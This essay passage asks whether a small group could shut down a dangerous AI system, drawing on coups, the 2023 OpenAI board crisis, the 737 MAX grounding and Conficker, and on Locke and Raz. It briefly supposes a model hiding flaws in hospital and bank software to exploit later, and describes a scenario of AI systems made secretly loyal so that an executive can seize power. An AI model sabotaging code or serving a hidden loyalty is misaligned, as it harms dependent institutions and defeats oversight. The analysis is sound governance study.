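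Chávez's supporters emphasise the crowds, while other accounts emphasise the split in the army. Venezuelans also disagreed about whether a coup had taken place. The Supreme Court ruled later that year that the officers had only filled a power vacuum, but it afterwards annulled that decision. Powell and Thyne cite US efforts against Chávez that year as an example of an outside power encouraging a coup, but how much the US did is also disputed.

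People who had accepted Chávez's removal stopped going along with Carmona because of his decree. A group that shut down one dangerous model and then closed all the developer's other products could lose its allies in the same way.

### The killing of Caesar

More than sixty men joined the conspiracy against Julius Caesar, according to the Roman biographer Suetonius, and a group of them stabbed him to death at a meeting of the Senate on 15 March 44 BC. The conspiracy's leaders, Marcus Brutus and Gaius Cassius, wanted to end one-man rule and restore the republic. They seem to have expected this to happen more or less by itself once Caesar was dead.

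Julius Caesar's assassins left his allies in place. At Brutus's insistence, they spared Mark Antony, who was consul, one of the two chief magistrates. Lepidus, another ally, had troops close to the city. The assassins retreated to the Capitoline Hill and negotiated. Two days after the killing, the Senate agreed to an amnesty for them but also confirmed Caesar's decisions and appointments. Many people owed their positions to those appointments, and even some of the conspirators stood to lose if they were cancelled.

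The settlement soon broke down. Caesar's will left money to the citizens of Rome, and the crowd at his funeral rioted and attacked the assassins' houses. Brutus and Cassius left Rome within weeks. Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir, Octavian, took control of the state the following year and had many of their opponents killed. Brutus and Cassius died in 42 BC after losing to Antony and Octavian at Philippi, in Greece. Octavian later defeated Antony and, as Augustus, ruled Rome alone.

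Cicero, the senator, was delighted by the killing but had not known of the plot. He complained to a friend that the assassins had acted with the courage of men and the foresight of children. Modern historians disagree about how much a better plan would have helped. Ronald Syme argued in *The Roman Revolution* (1939) that the republic was already failing and that power had passed to whoever commanded the armies, which would mean the assassins were trying to restore something that no longer functioned. Erich Gruen replied in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974) that its institutions had worked fairly well until the civil war that brought Caesar to power. That would have left the assassins more to work with, although five years of war and dictatorship had done a great deal of damage by then.

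A lasting shutdown would fail in a similar way if customers moved to an equally dangerous rival model.

### How Khrushchev's colleagues removed him

Soviet leaders made the first of two attempts to remove Nikita Khrushchev in June 1957, when a majority of the Presidium, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, voted to dismiss him. Khrushchev replied that only the much larger Central Committee could do so. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, helped fly its members to Moscow in military aircraft. Most of them owed their careers to Khrushchev and took his side, and he expelled his leading opponents from the Presidium.

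The conspirators of 1964 had learned from this. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee, and they recruited the head of the KGB, who controlled Khrushchev's guards and telephones. In October they called Khrushchev back from holiday and criticised him at length before the Presidium. He did not try to rally anyone. The Central Committee met on 14 October and accepted his resignation, officially because of his age and health. He lived quietly in retirement until 1971, and Brezhnev remained in power until he died in 1982.

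Historians still differ over whether Brezhnev or Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, was the main force behind Khrushchev's removal in 1964. William Taubman's biography of Khrushchev puts much of the blame for his fall on Khrushchev himself, who had antagonised one group after another with his reorganisations and sudden changes of policy. By 1964 he had few defenders left in the bodies that mattered. The public had no say and hardly reacted.

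Powell and Thyne would probably not count this as a coup, because the party's committee made the decision under its own rules. They leave out a similar case from Thailand in 2008, because the general who bluntly advised the prime minister to resign did so legally. Their data therefore miss some removals in which the plotters had so much support that they did not need to break the law. Under this report's definitions, Brezhnev's allies were no longer a small group by October, because they had already won over the institutions that could have restored Khrushchev.

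### Iraq after 2003

The overthrow of Saddam Hussein shows what can happen when a country loses its institutions at the same time as its ruler, although the American-led force that removed him was not a small group either. Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003, and Saddam never returned to power. Looters wrecked most of the ministries within days. In May, Paul Bremer, the American who headed the occupation authority, issued two orders. One removed senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs, which deprived the country of many of its experienced managers, doctors and teachers. The other dissolved the army and other security bodies, leaving hundreds of thousands of people without work, many of them still armed.

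James Pfiffner, a scholar of American government, concluded that both orders were serious mistakes that helped fuel the insurgency. Bremer has defended the second by saying that the army had already gone home, leaving nothing to dissolve. His critics answer that he could have called the soldiers back and paid them, as his predecessor had planned to do. Bremer is right that the army had gone home, but that does not explain why he turned away soldiers who might have returned.

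The occupiers had permanently removed Iraq's rulers but then lacked people who could keep order and run the country. Tens of thousands of Iraqis died in the violence that followed. Similarly, if officials closed a whole AI company to stop one system, they could lose staff who may be the only people who know how to move a hospital to a safer model, just when patients most needed their help.

### The capture of Maduro

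In January 2026, the United States removed another foreign leader and left nearly all of his government in place. On 3 January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, in a raid that took about two and a half hours, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. He pleaded not guilty. Dozens of people died in the operation, according to El Comercio's *Venezuela*, and the United Nations warned that it had undermined a basic principle of international law.

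Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took the oath as acting president two days later in the National Assembly, where her brother presided. WTOP News' *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada* (2026) reports that she used the ceremony to denounce Maduro's kidnapping, although she had already invited Donald Trump to work with her. The defence minister had backed her the day before. Trump said that María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, lacked the country's support and respect. He also warned that Rodríguez might face worse consequences than Maduro if she did not do the right thing.

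Some observers expected Maduro's old allies to turn on one another. According to El Comercio, a former US diplomat told the news agency AFP that the interior and defence ministers, who had both kept their posts, would gladly take Rodríguez's place. A political analyst also thought the government was unstable, but said its members understood that they had to at least appear united to stay in power.

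The analyst's view has held up better so far. Fermín (2026), in *A seis meses de la extracción*, counted more than 50 government appointments by Rodríguez in her first six months. Her 180-day mandate was due to expire on 3 July, and it was unclear what would follow, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). In October, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed Rodríguez and the generals among those who held power. A month later, she told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to take part in elections, according to Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026).

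The government's policies did change. By 8 March, human rights groups had confirmed the release of 621 political prisoners, and a new law had opened the oil industry to private companies. Washington obtained much of this by controlling Venezuela's oil revenue and threatening further force, and it needed a working government in Caracas to carry out its demands. The removal therefore succeeded quickly if the aim was to bring Maduro to court or Venezuelan oil to market, but ten months later Venezuelans still had no elected government.

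Powell and Thyne exclude removals in which foreigners are the main actors, so their success rate does not include the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. That case shows that outsiders with enough force can remove a leader without help from his institutions, although they may need those institutions soon afterward.

### When acquiescence was enough

The plotters needed active support wherever their plans depended on other people's work. Kapp needed officials to pay out money and workers to run the power stations, and Stauffenberg's fellow plotters needed battalions to occupy Berlin. Neutrality was of limited use to either group, because a clerk who stayed home left the soldiers unpaid even if he had not joined the other side.

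Small groups could remove a ruler with only the acquiescence of others when life could carry on much as before. Most Soviet citizens had no part in dismissing Khrushchev and went to work as usual the next day. Venezuela's ministers could keep running their departments under Rodríguez without approving of Maduro's capture. They had also just seen what American forces could do, so fear was a major reason they acquiesced.

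A shutdown requires less than a coup in one respect, since nobody has to operate a model that is off. But somebody still has to do the work the model did. If a hospital has no fallback, its staff must improvise one, and the group will need their active help, just as Kapp needed the clerks' help.

People who accept a ruler's removal can also change their minds quickly. Carmona lost this acceptance by issuing one decree, and Caesar's killers lost it at his funeral, less than a week after the Senate granted them amnesty. In both cases, people had accepted the removal before they knew what would come with it.

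### Why the cases do not give a probability for AI

These cases are a weak basis for a forecast because the success rate depends on which ones are counted. Four of the eight removals and attempts described here put the ruler out of power for good: those of Caesar, Khrushchev, Saddam and Maduro. That is 50%, which matches the coup statistics. But foreign armies removed Saddam and Maduro, and without those two cases the rate falls to two in six, or 33%. Brezhnev's allies had won over the institutions before they removed Khrushchev, so a forecast for a small group without wider support should probably exclude that case too. That leaves one success in five, or 20%, which is the killing of Caesar, and his assassins still lost the republic they were trying to save.

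Adding more cases would not solve this problem. These eight were chosen because they are well documented and ended in different ways, so the proportions of outcomes among them reflect that choice. The larger datasets avoid this fault, but they cover people who chose when to act, and they define success as holding office for a week or changing institutions. Nobody has a comparable list of attempts by small groups to shut down AI systems that many institutions relied on. Before using 50%, 33% or 20% to estimate the chance that such a shutdown would succeed, someone would have to show that an AI system's hosts and customers behave enough like a ruler's officers and courtiers for those rates to apply.

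## What happened when a few people with formal authority stopped an organisation or service?

Unlike most people who plotted against rulers, OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove their chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he was running the company again five days later. Aviation regulators used a comparable right to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months. Both groups had formal authority, so that authority can't explain why only the regulators' decision lasted.

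### The OpenAI board's powers

Six directors controlled OpenAI's business through a nonprofit. According to the legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), this structure was meant to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes first. The company's charter went further, stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought such statements may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided to dismiss Altman, because it was less clear whose interests they had to serve.

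OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, so four votes out of six were enough. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Sam Altman's dismissal one minute before the public did, Fortune (2023) reported.

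Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said in a deposition in October 2025 that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. He waited until he could win the vote, as coup plotters wait for good odds. He gave much less thought to what would happen afterwards, and told the lawyers that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

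### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned.

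Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. His dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion and paid some senior employees millions of dollars each. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but no deal followed. Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch.

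On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. According to the letter, quoted in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Published signature counts differ because people kept signing. An early report had more than 500 names from a staff of about 700, Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670, and later reports give more than 700 out of about 770. By the later counts, at least nine in ten employees had signed.

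Microsoft's offer made signing much less risky. Suppose an employee would gain 1 from Altman's return but lose 3 if she signed and the board stood firm, because she would then have to quit or break her word. Under the joining condition from coups, P > c/(b + c), she should sign only if she thinks the letter has more than a 75% chance of working. If a guaranteed job at Microsoft cuts her loss to 0.25, the threshold falls to 20% (0.25/1.25).

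The board was at first ready to test whether people would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). But after a weekend of pressure from colleagues, Sutskever apologised on Monday and signed the letter demanding that he and his fellow directors resign. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs on 22 November under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The dismissal would count as a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day test for coups.

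The old directors did win some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The company never published a written report of the findings, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation.

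A future board would find it harder to do the same. Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). If there were nine such directors, that would be six votes instead of the five needed for a simple majority.

### What the directors knew

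Much more about the directors' reasons came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The memo was 52 pages long (The Star, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). Altman told the court that he was honest.

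Murati's testimony was in some ways the most damaging, because she had worked to bring Altman back. She said that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She also said he once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle who was right about the events of 2023.

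The case against Altman also had weaknesses. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of his screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had sent the memo to the independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared that it would leak and that Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The directors may have needed secrecy to get as far as a vote, but it meant that they had not tested their case on anyone else.

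### Would anyone press the button?

In his essay in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman used the affair to argue that the people in charge would put off shutting down a dangerous AI and then give way to the outcry. One reason they would hesitate is that acting in time removes the proof that acting was necessary. In January 1986, NASA's leaders launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather despite explicit warnings, and the whole crew died. If they had postponed the launch, the shuttle would not have exploded, and people could have called the delay needless.

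Newman also argues that people can nearly always justify waiting a little longer. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have caused a long delay. Managers kept reading the forecasts optimistically. Each decision to wait may have been reasonable, but together they left too little time to move the rocket.

Newman had heard that three of OpenAI's directors moved quickly and in secret to remove Sam Altman because they were afraid Sutskever would change his mind. By Newman's account, which was partly rumour, they had no good explanation ready, had not won over important people and did not manage what followed. Sutskever's later testimony confirms the haste, though he blamed it on inexperience. Newman expected a far worse outcry than the one over Altman if an AI that was part of the world economy were switched off.

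### Did the board fail for want of a reason?

One reader of Newman's essay thought a good reason for dismissing Altman would have saved the board. The reader pointed out that many people supported the dismissal at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad. They turned against the board when no reason emerged.

There is good evidence that outsiders lacked an explanation for Altman's dismissal. The company soon ruled out a safety or security problem and attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications", according to another article in Fortune (2023). In their letter, employees complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

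The missing explanation does not fully explain why the decision was reversed, because Sutskever and Murati knew the reasons as well as anyone and both changed sides. Sutskever said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati thought the board's process had caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). This supports Newman, because the fear of losing the company outweighed reasons that both of them accepted.

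But Sutskever and Murati had evidence of dishonest management, which is a much weaker reason to risk the company than evidence that one of its models was about to kill people. Their behaviour counts against the claim that any real reason would have been enough, but it does not show what they would have done about an imminent disaster.

A better explanation might also have swayed the staff through Murati. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that her own choice would decide it. In the example of ten institutions with different thresholds, the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the second one joined. If Murati had told the staff on Friday evening that she shared the directors' concerns, some of them might have waited before taking sides. The directors would have needed to secure that commitment from her before the vote, and they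 apparently did not.

### Dismissing an executive is not stopping a model

The pressure that forced the reversal came mainly from investors and employees. ChatGPT kept running throughout the crisis, so its users had little reason to join in. Anyone who stopped the model itself would also face pressure from hospitals, banks and officials who needed it back, which makes Newman's warning more serious.

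On the other hand, the board was unusually vulnerable to a threat of resignation because it needed the staff to keep OpenAI running without Altman. A group that only wanted to keep a model off would not need 700 people to keep working. The employees' letter said that the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing it to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The employees cited this as evidence that the directors were unfit to run the company. Sutskever disagreed with the remark at the time, but testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true. The directors' position would be sensible for a group convinced that a model was about to cause a catastrophe.

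Even so, destroying OpenAI would not have guaranteed that its models were shut down. Microsoft had the rights to use them and the computers to run them, and it would have had most of the staff. Altman could also speak for himself, negotiate and accept another job, which made him a much better focus for a campaign than a model that could do none of these things.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

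The 737 MAX is a closer comparison for a shutdown, because regulators stopped a product in daily use. Boeing had installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

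Regulators then acted in quick succession:

- **Monday 11 March:** China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX. They had almost a hundred, about a quarter of those in service. Indonesia followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had originally certified the aircraft, told other countries that it was still safe to fly.
- **Tuesday 12 March:** Singapore, Australia and Britain closed their airspace to it, and the European Union's regulator grounded it across the bloc. That evening the FAA said that it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
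- **Wednesday 13 March:** Canada grounded it, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike. The United States did the same a few hours later, and Boeing said it supported the decision.

China grounded the MAX without proof of what caused the second crash, because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar ways less than five months apart. Each regulator could ground the aircraft in its own country without anyone else's agreement, whereas a single cloud host would need others to act before an AI system was completely shut down. As more regulators acted, the FAA's position became harder to defend. By Wednesday most of the world's 387 MAX aircraft were out of service, and the FAA would have had to explain why American passengers should board a plane that Europe and China considered unsafe.

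Airlines had strong reasons to comply. Flying a grounded aircraft is illegal, an airline that did so could lose its licence, and no insurer would cover the flight. So much airspace was closed to the MAX that many international routes were impossible. Passengers were already asking to change their bookings. The airlines also had other aircraft. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, had 34 in a fleet of about 750, and they made less than 5% of its daily flights. The order also covered their competitors, so no airline would lose customers to a rival that kept flying the MAX.

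Compliance was still expensive. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. But nobody forced an early reversal. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until 2023. Because the grounding had conditions for ending it, Boeing had more to gain from meeting them than from campaigning against the grounding.

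People accepted the very costly grounding of the MAX when they could see the reason for it, which supports Newman's critic. But the months before the grounding support Newman. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond if the software misfired and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That seemed defensible until the second crash, which killed another 157 people and finally convinced everyone that the MAX had to be grounded. People who fear an AI catastrophe worry that there might not be a second chance.

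### The volunteers who contained Conficker

Nobody had the authority to stop Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from late 2008. Its makers could use the infected machines as a botnet, a network of computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Each day, every machine calculated the same list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. The makers needed to register only one of those addresses to send instructions to all the machines.

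Security researchers worked out the formula, so they could register or block the addresses before the makers did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, two dozen technology companies formed the Conficker Working Group with universities and institutes to do this. The group depended on the goodwill of the registries that manage addresses ending in .com or in a country's code. ICANN coordinates the internet's address system but has little power over the national registries. Its *Conficker Summary and Review* names trust as a critical element of the work.

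In March 2009, the makers released a version that produced 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred of these registries. Each machine tried 500 of them at random. If the volunteers missed a single address and the makers found it, about 1% of the machines (500/50,000) would reach it that day. With five million machines infected, that would be 50,000 machines, enough to do some damage. Partial blocking was therefore still worth doing, unlike a partial shutdown of a hosted model.

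The volunteers largely cut the worm off from its makers, which Chapman's *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (2011) described as lopping off its head. Nearly everyone interviewed for The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report that the US Department of Homeland Security paid for, considered this part a success. That judgement is a little generous, because the makers had also programmed infected machines to pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses could not prevent. In April 2009 another version appeared on computers that already had the worm.

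The volunteers also could not make anyone clean a computer. Owners often did not know that they had the worm, and removing it without their permission would have been illegal in many countries. The group called its failure to get infected computers cleaned its biggest, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of machines still carried the worm in January 2011. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for the worm's makers, but the group had no power to arrest them. Volunteers trying to contain a leaked AI model would have the same difficulty with copies on other people's computers.

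They would also face opposition that the Conficker group did not. Apart from its makers, nobody wanted the worm. Almost all the addresses were meaningless strings of letters, so blocking them disrupted very little, and no hospital depended on them.

### What the stops that held had in common

| Case | Visible harm | Recognised office | Substitutes | Others acting at the same time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
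| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | None shown to the public | Yes | Two interim chief executives in three days | No, staff and investors opposed it | Reversed in five days |
| 737 MAX grounding | 346 deaths in two crashes | Yes | Other aircraft | Dozens of regulators | Held until regulators approved the repairs |
| Blocking of Conficker's addresses | Millions of infected computers | No | None needed | Companies and registries in many countries | Mostly held, but the machines stayed infected |

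In both of the stops that held, people could see the harm, those who had to do without the thing stopped lost little, and many organisations acted together. The regulators also held a recognised office, which matters most when someone has to give up something valuable. Airlines would probably not have parked their aircraft if a group of volunteers had asked them to. People accept the closure of a failing bank partly because they know the officials who order it have the right to do so.

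There are too few cases to tell how much each feature matters. The grounding of the 737 MAX had all four, but it might have held with only three. Visible harm is not always necessary, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 held without it. That withdrawal did have the other three features, and it was backed by legal penalties.

OpenAI's directors had only their formal authority. A small group trying to prevent a disaster would usually have no visible harm to point to either, because it would be acting before the harm occurred. It would therefore depend more on substitutes and on others acting with it. Both take time to arrange, so engineers who became alarmed one afternoon would probably have neither by that evening.

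## Would a small group be justified in acting alone?

Suppose that late on a Friday, three engineers find logs suggesting that their company's model has been hiding flaws in the software it writes for hospitals and banks. They fear it will exploit those flaws over the weekend. The chief executive has seen the logs and thinks they show a harmless bug. The engineers can access the servers but have no authority to stop the model, and stopping it would cut off a service that thousands of institutions rely on. Colleagues might well restore it by Monday, but that does not settle whether the engineers should try to stop it.

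### The case for acting

Most people accept that someone who can prevent a grave harm with a modest sacrifice should do so, even if it isn't their job. The engineers could soon be out of work, but that is a small sacrifice if many people would otherwise die. They also can't excuse themselves by pointing out that colleagues with the same access have done nothing, since all the riders who passed the trapped man on the escalator near Boston could have made the same excuse.

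A small group has a stronger case for acting alone when there is no time to ask anyone. The English philosopher John Locke thought that a traveller may kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, but not a man who refuses to return £100 that the traveller gave him to hold. The second man takes far more money, but the traveller can sue him, whereas no court can bring a dead man back to life. By the same reasoning, the group has its best case if the harm would be irreparable and would come before anybody with authority could act. If there is time, the group should spend it trying to persuade the people with authority.

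Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) also allows rulers to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, because legislatures are too slow and cannot foresee every emergency. One example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. This is closer to a shutdown than the robbery is, because the hospitals that would lose the model, like the owner of the house, have done nothing wrong. But Locke gave this power, which he called prerogative, to the executive, whom the people had trusted with it. A chief executive or an official can claim such trust more easily than three engineers can.

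A developer has a stronger duty than a passer-by because it made and released the model. The example of leaded petrol in Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), a short article on the risks of acting alone, shows how far this duty might go. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect and regulate pollution, so nobody was likely to catch mistakes made by the petrol's designer. Armstrong concludes that the designer should have taken much more care, and that companies must take responsibility themselves wherever regulation is known to fail. He adds that regulators are unlikely to remove a harmful product once it is very popular, and the same could easily be true of a frontier model.

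Employees who helped build the model may have part of this duty if their managers neglect it. However, the developer encouraged hospitals to rely on its model, so it owes them a warning and some help when the model stops. Three engineers working in secret could not provide the warning or the help.

### Resistance to tyranny

A group might also compare itself to people resisting a tyrant. Locke held that people who live under a power that nobody had the right to exercise, and who have no judge on earth to turn to, may decide for themselves whether to resist. He didn't think this would cause constant disorder, because resistance doesn't succeed until the majority feel the wrong and are tired of it. This makes his argument harder to apply to a group trying to prevent a disaster that nobody has felt yet. But he also argued that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as escape it, since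 escape may be impossible once it is complete.

The comparison with a tyrant does not fit the shutdown of a model that merely has a dangerous fault, but it fits better when someone is using AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe one way this could happen in their paper for Forethought. The head of an AI company could order its systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that armies use. The three researchers think that people who seized power with AI could perhaps keep it indefinitely. Engineers who discovered such a plot could not appeal to the chief executive, because he would be running it, and they might be the last people able to stop him.

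Writers who allowed people to depose or kill tyrants usually required that the wrong be grave, that milder remedies had failed, and that the attempt have a reasonable prospect of success without leaving people worse off. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas retold a story about an old woman in Syracuse who prayed for the tyrant Dionysius to stay alive, because she had wished for the end of two earlier tyrants and each time a worse one had followed. Engineers who shut down a dangerous model would face the same problem if its customers moved to a worse one.

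Aquinas thought that public authorities, not a few private people, should deal with tyrants. John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, told private Christians to submit, but he said magistrates appointed to restrain kings betray the people if they ignore a king's abuses. On this view, a director or safety officer whose job is to check an AI company may have a duty to act that an ordinary engineer does not.

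The three engineers have appealed to the chief executive but not to the directors or a regulator, so a shutdown is not yet a last resort unless they have run out of time. Their chance of success depends on what they want to achieve. They would probably fail to shut the model down permanently, but if the danger is confined to the weekend, keeping it off until Monday would be enough. A shutdown that colleagues reversed within an hour would disrupt the hospitals without protecting anyone. Henning von Tresckow would have rejected the condition that an act must have a prospect of success, because he valued the plot against Hitler as an example even if it failed. But engineers who want to make a point can resign and speak publicly without cutting hospitals off from the model.

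### The case against acting

The engineers would be risking other people's safety as well as their own jobs. A shutdown could leave a hospital unable to treat a patient who knows nothing about the logs, whereas someone who wades into a pond to save a child ruins only their own clothes. Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* that no "number of men" can make binding laws for the rest unless the people have consented and appointed them. By that standard, having the passwords does not give the engineers the authority to decide for everyone else.

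The engineers could answer that nobody asked the patient before the company released the model either. This is a fair criticism of the release, but it doesn't give them the patient's permission. The situation has also changed, because before the release the hospital still had staff who could do the work by hand.

The engineers may also be wrong about the model. They have seen only a few hours of logs, they are frightened, and because they are working in secret, nobody outside the group can correct them. Ilya Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence against Sam Altman and still came to regret how much of it was second-hand. Even if the engineers are right, they probably know very little about what happens on a hospital ward when the model stops.

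The engineers may also have mixed motives. One of them might have a grievance against the chief executive, have an offer from a rival company or badly want to be the person who saved the world. But a shutdown would usually go against their financial interests, since employees who own shares would lose money if the company's main product disappeared. That makes it more likely that the engineers are sincere, though they could still be badly mistaken.

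Even people who are extremely worried about AI often want many countries to make the decision together. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. They want the world to build an Off Switch, which is their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI whenever it decides to. They count international legitimacy as an advantage of their plan, but still rate the risk that it would lock in a harmful regime as medium. The engineers could reply that no such switch exists this Friday. That is true, and it strengthens their case if the danger cannot wait, but any group that wanted to act quickly could make the same argument.

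### Power over the people who depend on the system

A group that can shut down a system everyone relies on has power over everyone, even if it never shuts the system down. Suppose an AI company's directors are in a tax dispute with a government and hint that the model running its hospitals may need urgent safety work. The directors could stop the service for a day, restore it when the government gave way, and do the same a year later.

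The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, however kindly that person behaves. Locke saw a similar danger in good rulers. People let them act outside the law because they use that freedom well, and worse rulers then claim the same freedom. If the three engineers saved thousands of lives, the next group to shut down a model would cite them as a precedent, whatever its own reasons.

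An incomplete shutdown could be more dangerous than a complete one. Forethought warns that a few executives or officials could one day gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could use it to take control of a country. A group that withdrew such a system from the public but kept its internal copies running would have given itself that exclusive access, and it could call the withdrawal a safety measure. People should be much less willing to trust such a group than one that also stops its own copies, because the latter has given up most of what it could gain from abusing its power.

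Forethought recommends that developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties and keep their security strong enough to stop even senior executives from misusing the models. Sharing would make it harder for one company to threaten a hospital, since the hospital could turn to someone else. More organisations would also have to cooperate to shut down a dangerous system completely.

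These arguments don't prove that nobody should be able to stop a model. Somebody already has the access needed to shut it down, and a company that can keep a dangerous system running against everyone's wishes also has power over people. The engineers' critics have a stronger case against a shutdown power that its holders can use in secret, for any reason, without answering to anyone afterwards.

### Two accounts of legitimacy

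The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to describe people's belief that an authority has a right to rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). By that definition, the engineers' shutdown would be legitimate if enough people thought it was. But many philosophers want a standard by which those beliefs can be mistaken.

In some theories, whether a decision is legitimate depends on how it was made. For Locke, people have to obey a government only if they have consented to it. Later writers have argued that a decision is legitimate only if everyone relevant could take an equal part in making it. The engineers' decision meets neither condition. The hospital agreed to a contract that may let the company suspend the service, but it never agreed to let three employees overrule the company, and it took no part in the decision.

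A less strict version of the consent requirement is met if people would agree under ideal conditions. If someone had asked the hospital a year earlier whether engineers who found evidence of sabotage could stop the model for a weekend, it would quite possibly have said yes. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects that such hypothetical consent shows only that an arrangement is morally defensible, and that legitimacy requires actual consent. His objection seems right here, because the company could have asked the hospital and did not.

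The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues instead, in *The Problem of Authority*, that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions makes people more likely to do what they already have good reason to do than relying on their own judgement would. For example, a patient who wants to recover usually does better by taking the dose a doctor prescribes than by guessing.

Raz's account gives the engineers a stronger case. The hospital already has good reason to protect its patients, and the engineers have seen logs that it can't see, so it should probably trust them about whether the model is dangerous. But the hospital knows much more than they do about which patients would suffer if the model stopped at two in the morning. The engineers might therefore have the authority to tell the hospital to stop using the model, but not to decide exactly when.

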